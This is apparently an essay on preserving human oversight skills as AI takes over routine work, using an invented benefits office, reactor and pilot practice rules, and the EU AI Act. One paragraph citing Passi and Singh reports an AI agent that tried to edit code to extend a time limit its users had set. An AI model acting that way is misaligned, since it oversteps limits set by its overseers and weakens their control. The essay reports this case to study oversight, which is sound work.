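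The alarm should therefore go off when an office cannot show that it is above the floor, rather than when someone proves that it is below. This rule produces more false alarms, especially with many figures. If each of seven figures has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, each round has a 30 percent chance of at least one. The office can retest within a few weeks of a warning and begin inexpensive retraining in the meantime. If a warning counts as confirmed only when the same figure triggers it on both tests, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2 percent, provided the two tests are independent.

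An alarm should also respond to slow decline. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking changes over long periods because no single step in a gradual loss looks catastrophic. If the office only compared each result with the previous one and ignored falls of less than five points, detection could drop by four points a year for five years without an alarm. Comparing every result with the first one prevents this, but the tests must be similarly difficult. The OECD repeats some questions from one survey to the next to keep its results comparable, and the office could keep a few files secret and reuse them with reviewers who have not seen them.

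### Targets that people learn to meet

Once the office publishes its minimum levels, people have a reason to meet them without maintaining the skills being measured. A target for detecting errors needs a limit on false alarms, since reviewers could otherwise meet it by overturning every decision. If the office set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by overturning correct refusals. Managers might also raise scores by training everyone on back-pay errors the week before the test.

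The easiest way to inflate an average score is to change who takes the test. Suppose 35 reviewers catch 90 percent of errors and five catch 60 percent. The true average is about 86 percent, but it rises to 90 percent if those five are on leave on the day of the test. The OECD's first survey of adults had a similar problem, though not an intentional one. It gave no score to people who could not complete the questionnaire because of a language barrier, so it understated how many had low skills. For the latest round, interviewers carried a short questionnaire in 43 languages. People who completed only that questionnaire account for 1.6 percentage points of the 31 percent with low skills, and the OECD leaves them out when it compares the two rounds.

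Publishing the floors is still worthwhile, because claimants cannot object to a standard they have never seen. The office can publish the floors and results but keep the test files and dates secret. Someone outside management should choose the files and list every absent reviewer, who takes the test later. Keeping one measure without a target, such as an occasional covert test with a fictional claim, also helps. If the published scores rise while that measure stays flat, reviewers have probably learned the test.

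### A tracking sheet for the benefits office

The sheet below covers the office's first two rounds of testing, six months apart. All its figures are invented. "Warning" means that the office cannot be confident it meets the limit, or that one resignation would breach it.

| Capability | What the office measures | First result | Latest result | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging evidence | Wrongful refusals that reviewers catch without the checker | 90% | 87% | At least 85% | Warning |
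| Judging evidence | Correct refusals that they overturn in the same test | 5% | 6% | At most 10% | Met |
| Knowing what one values | Board members who can state and defend their own limit on wrongful refusals | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | At least 4 | Met |
| Deliberating with others | Members who can state the best opposing reason the day after a meeting | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | At least 4 | **Breached** |
| Deciding together | Fewest people who can settle a decision, with any AI allies | 4 | 4 | At least 4 | Met |
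| Taking back a decision | Claims that 12 qualified reviewers decide by hand in a week | 440 | 420 | At least 400 | Warning |
| Taking back a decision | Days to remove the AI's authority without the supplier | 2 | 3 | At most 5 | Met |

- **Summary:** One of seven figures is beyond its limit, and two are on warning.
- **Events since the first round:** The supplier changed how the system reads payslips. The board began to use an AI assistant to draft members' reasons.
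- **Possible causes:** Detection fell by five points among reviewers with the checker and by one point among those without it, which could be chance. No reviewers left. The board has not yet compared meetings with and without the assistant.
- **Background figures, with no target:** The AI decides four kinds of claim without the board, up from one. Reviewers rate their own control at 8 out of 10, as before.
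- **Tests:** An outside examiner holds the files. All 40 reviewers took part, two of them a week late.
- **Next steps:** Repeat the detection test within three weeks, and interview the board again after its next meeting. Run the full set of tests in six months, or earlier after a serious event.

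## Keeping capabilities alive when the measures fall

The benefits office's tracking sheet has one breach and two warnings, and a training course for everyone would probably fix only part of the problem. Reviewers catch fewer wrongful refusals than they did six months ago, but the office does not yet know whether they have forgotten how to read payslips or have stopped looking at them. The board members who cannot state the best opposing reason let an assistant write their arguments, so they may not have forgotten anything.

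The office's tests can separate most of these cases:

| What the office observes | Probable failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer misses planted errors even with plenty of time | Lost skill | Practice |
| She catches them in a test but misses them in her daily files | Inattention or deference | Redesigned work |
| She reports errors and the refusals go out anyway | Missing authority | New rules |
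| Board members cannot explain each other's reasons | Weak deliberation | New procedures for the board |

Inattention and loss of skill will often occur together. A reviewer who stops opening the payslips also stops practising, so if the office doesn't correct the inattention, the reviewer will eventually lose skill too.

### Rules that require practice

Some industries already require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, federal regulations (eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*) require power reactor operators to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary.

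eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Simulator landings count. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more while a check pilot observes, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Both minimums require a certain amount of activity but don't specify how much of it people must do by hand. If the benefits office copied the reactor rule word for word, a reviewer could meet it by approving AI decisions for seven shifts a quarter. The annual test and the rehearsed emergencies are therefore at least as important as the shifts.

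Aviation also shows what can happen when a regulator recommends practice without tracking it. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no way to measure how often pilots did so and had not determined whether its advice had changed anything. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. The report also cited a 2010 study in which pilots' average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) now covers manual flying and the monitoring of automated systems, but only as guidance and recommended practice.

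Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to detect rather than on hours.

The benefits office could set aside 200 randomly chosen claims a week, 5 percent of the total, for reviewers to decide from a blank form. Each reviewer would get five a week. At an hour per claim, that is 65 hours a quarter, slightly more than a reactor operator's minimum. The AI system would decide the same claims, but nobody would see its answers until the reviewers had recorded theirs, and a panel would settle any differences. Reviewers would get feedback on real files, and claimants would have some protection from a reviewer who was out of practice.

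The office would also learn about the AI's mistakes from the sample. If the AI gets 5 percent of claims wrong, about ten of the 200 would contain mistakes, some of which might be of a kind nobody had thought to plant in a test.

This would take 200 hours a week. Checking the same claims in the ordinary way takes about 73, so the office would need another 127 hours, or three to four extra reviewers. Fictional files would be less risky for claimants. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice can teach specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution, however, that exercises may not reproduce the range of cases found in routine work.

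### Redesigning the work

Practice will not help a reviewer who can recognise back pay but doesn't look for it. For this problem, Mitchell and colleagues have collected remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction. Several of them deliberately slow people down:

- *Pre-commitment.* The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the AI's.
- *Delay and choice.* She decides whether and when to see the AI's answer at all.
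- *Reasoning probes.* At an important moment, the screen asks her what her approval assumes, or what evidence would change her mind.
- *Action gating.* The AI cannot take a consequential step until she has explicitly verified it, and the screen may offer her several options instead of one to accept or reject.

Friction takes time, so an office cannot add it everywhere. If pre-commitment adds six minutes to a 22-minute file, the 40 reviewers can check only about 3,140 of the week's 4,000 claims. Requiring it only for the 400 claims with irregular income adds 40 hours a week, roughly one reviewer's time. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations treat expert attention as scarce, by specifying what the AI may do without approval and letting software check whatever needs no judgement.

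Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the overseers. If reviewers spend less and less time on each file while their approval rate stays the same, or stop asking for extra documents when the stakes rise, they have probably stopped reviewing. Missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for performance evaluation, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

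Other remedies change the job itself. Nobody should oversee an AI system if they benefit when its output is approved, and managers should drop volume targets that discourage careful reading. Breaks, rotation between tasks and separate roles still work after the overseer's judgement has declined, whereas a reasoning probe relies on the judgement it is supposed to protect.

Most of this is still a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues call for researchers to design and evaluate such mechanisms for AI agents, and they note early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The difference is real, but some people may still adapt quite well.

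Warnings alone seem to do little, since even doctors who had training about AI followed its wrong advice. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people need to experience being misled by AI in a safe setting, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened pathogen. This argument rests on misinformation research and informal observations from Komissarov's own courses, so the approach is worth a trial in the office but not yet a large budget.

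Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on ordinary lab tasks. They point out that someone who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion as well as action, because the agent also chooses how to reach it. In one of their examples, an AI system built to automate research ran into the time limit its users had set for experiments, and it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Someone who saw only the result would have had no reason to object.

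Passi and Singh therefore argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it behaves, and intervening in time. Organisations tend to provide a pause button for intervention and neglect the other three. Passi and Singh ask builders to make it easier to trace an output back to the steps that produced it, and to give users practical ways to constrain an agent before it starts. They ask organisations that deploy agents to ensure they can access the records of any incident, and not to assign oversight to people without giving them the time, training and authority to carry it out.

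The board could combine pre-commitment with a rule that, before each vote, one member restates the best argument on the other side until its supporters agree she has understood it. These rules would take perhaps half an hour a meeting. Together with a minimum number of human votes, they would address the breach on the tracking sheet more directly than a course on critical thinking.

### Help that leaves people better at working alone

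Unaided practice takes time, and learners' mistakes can harm other people. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of AI assistance meant to reduce those mistakes while still letting people learn. The paper studies driving, where software can share the controls with a learner. Ordinary shared control blends the learner's inputs with the software's, so a learner who takes a corner well may not know how much of it she did herself.

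Their method estimates how much a learner could gain from each situation on the road:

*learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help*

The difference is small if she has already mastered the situation, and also if it is so hard that she would fail even with help. It is large where she can succeed with help but not yet alone. The software rescales learnability to lie between 0 and 1, looks a few moves ahead, and steers her along a route that balances learnability against doing well at the task. In the most instructive places it also withdraws:

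*help = usual help × (1 − learnability)*

If the software normally contributes 80 percent of the control and learnability is 0.75, its share drops to 20 percent.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this with 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove laps of a racetrack and thirty practised parallel parking. In each group, ten people practised with nudging, ten with ordinary shared control, and ten with no help. Everyone drove alone before and after the practice.

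On the racetrack, people who practised with nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising, and their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than the nudged group's. In the parking task, nudging's advantage was clearest when people started from an angle they had not practised. From that angle, the nudged group improved more than seven times as much as the group with ordinary shared control, although ordinary shared control led to the fewest collisions during practice.

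The method is a promising compromise between safety and learning. But each experiment lasted about an hour, and Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether the gains persisted. The participants were also learning a new task, so the results are evidence about how people acquire a skill, not whether experts keep one.

An office could apply the idea without the software by choosing which files to give a trainee. In an invented example, trainees correctly decide 97 percent of simple wage claims with the AI's help and 95 percent without it. The figures are 90 and 55 percent for claims with back pay, and 50 and 45 percent for claims with income from three countries. These trainees should spend most of their practice on back pay, where the gap is largest, with fewer hints than usual. This method requires someone who knows the right answers, so it would not work for the board's decisions about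 which errors to tolerate.

### Authority and the law

Practice and friction don't help someone whose objections change nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS adds that people who have the power to override a system may not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. The benefits office could reduce that fear by promising not to penalise reviewers for overrides they made in good faith and can explain.

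The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions compulsory. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 4 applies to AI systems more broadly. It originally required organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*). The EU weakened this requirement in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

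The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places systems that govern access to essential services in the first group, so a benefits office in the EU would probably have until December 2027 to comply.

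The Act's omissions matter more for a slow decline than the delay does. Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could cope while an automated component is unavailable. Arguably, an office whose reviewers have forgotten how to decide a claim no longer meets Article 26, but this will probably go unnoticed if nobody has to test them.

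Technical standards could fill part of the gap, since the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets them. The bodies drafting them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The remaining standards could still require suppliers to include a way to plant test cases and a mode that hides the AI's answer until a person has recorded their own.

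Governments have also begun to discuss human control more generally. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, proposes a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Endorsing human control as a principle requires little of governments. The compact would protect people's ability to control AI, as well as their right to do so, if its independent checks covered how well people perform without AI and not only the AI systems.

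### An option that disappears if nobody uses it

Compulsory practice is awkward for capability theory, which generally leaves people free not to use an opportunity. Someone who skips an election can still vote in the next one, but a skill that goes unused may disappear. A reviewer who freely chooses not to practise can therefore lose the option of using her skill without ever deciding to give it up. If she loses 10 percent of her remaining skill each month, she has about 28 percent left after a year.

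A government that wants people to keep such an ability therefore has to care whether they use it. This opens it to accusations of paternalism, meaning interfering with people's choices for their own good. An adult who would rather let AI write her letters and do her sums might reasonably ask why anyone else should object.

The charge of paternalism mostly fails in the benefits office, because reviewers practise for the claimants' sake and the office pays them to do it. A hospital isn't being paternalistic when it makes its surgeons train. But the practice has to be part of the paid job, because an office that expected reviewers to keep up their skills in the evenings would be making them work unpaid.

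Rotation makes the duty lighter. Instead of giving every reviewer five hand-decided claims a week, the office could give 20 a week to ten reviewers at a time, for one month in four. A reviewer who lost 10 percent of her skill each month off would be down to about 73 percent by her next turn, but the office would always have ten people practicing and another ten who had stopped within the past month. Reviewers who hate the work could swap turns with those who enjoy it.

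A society could also rely on volunteers, as some towns do for firefighting. Some people will always like to reason without AI, and if there are enough of them, nobody else has to. This respects everyone's choices, but the volunteers may be too few or may all come from one part of society. Everyone else would then depend on them to say when an institution had gone wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Elizabeth Anderson's view that citizens should be able to question decisions as equals.

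The hardest case is an adult who neglects an ability that mainly concerns her own life. Her learning may benefit others too, as in the knowledge-collapse model, which is a reason to subsidise it but seems a weak reason to compel her. It might be better to protect her opportunity to regain the ability, through cheap courses, patient teachers and software that lets her turn off its help. If she could relearn the ability in the time she is likely to have, this opportunity is nearly as good as keeping the ability. Compulsion is easier to justify when relearning would take longer than an emergency allows, as it would for reactor operators and probably for some reviewers.

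This answer works less well for knowing what one values. Someone who has lost touch with her own aims may not notice, so she may never sign up for the course. Forcing her to take it would not help either, because nobody can order a person to have aims of her own.

Children are a separate case because they have not yet acquired the abilities that adults are free to neglect. Nussbaum accepts that a state may require children to use some capabilities, as compulsory schooling does. The two largest US school districts acted on a similar idea in September 2026, when New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*).

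A ban protects the practice that builds a skill, but it also removes help that might build the skill faster. A Stanford review found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Enforcement is also a problem. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a third of the programmers used AI after being told not to. New York's version seems easier to defend, because younger children are still learning to read and calculate and can return to AI later. Both districts could learn a lot by testing students without AI, both now and in two years, and comparing them with students in similar districts that have no ban.

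### Who pays, and when to buy something else

The benefits office's practice claims would add almost 9 percent to its reviewers' hours. Taxpayers would pay for those hours, while most of the gain would go to claimants who never learn that a reviewer's skill saved their income. Paying for practice is harder for a private company, because a rival that skips it can charge less for years before anything goes wrong. A national rule requiring practice removes that advantage for domestic rivals but not for foreign ones.

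The organisations that most need such a rule also have the most reason to resist it. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the best checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm lets its staff's skill fall further than one that bears all of it, so the 50 percent floor costs it about 80 percent more. Whoever imposes a minimum should therefore expect complaints about the expense, and should not take large complaints as evidence that the minimum is too high.

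Sometimes the money is better spent on a second checker or on a plan for suspending the service. Gan and Gan stress that their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work.

Whether a second checker is worth buying depends largely on how often it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose each is down 5 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once for about one day a year. If half of the first checker's failures also stop the second, because neither can read a new payslip format, both are down for about nine days. For comparing an income figure with a payslip, an independent second checker would probably protect claimants better than several hours of practice a week. Someone would still have to decide which checker was right when the two disagreed.

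Stopping is best when delay does little harm. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an office that stopped all payments for a week would leave people without money for food. But the office could suspend only refusals, and provisionally pay the people affected until the checker was working again. It would pay some people who did not qualify and recover only part of that money. If interruptions are short and rare, this might still cost less than keeping everyone ready to check refusals at full speed.

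A second checker or a pause cannot settle what the board meant by "monthly income", or get claims decided for months after the office has dropped its supplier. The office could therefore let machines compare figures, hold back refusals when the machines fail, and spend most of its practice hours on disputed files and on deciding claims from a blank form.
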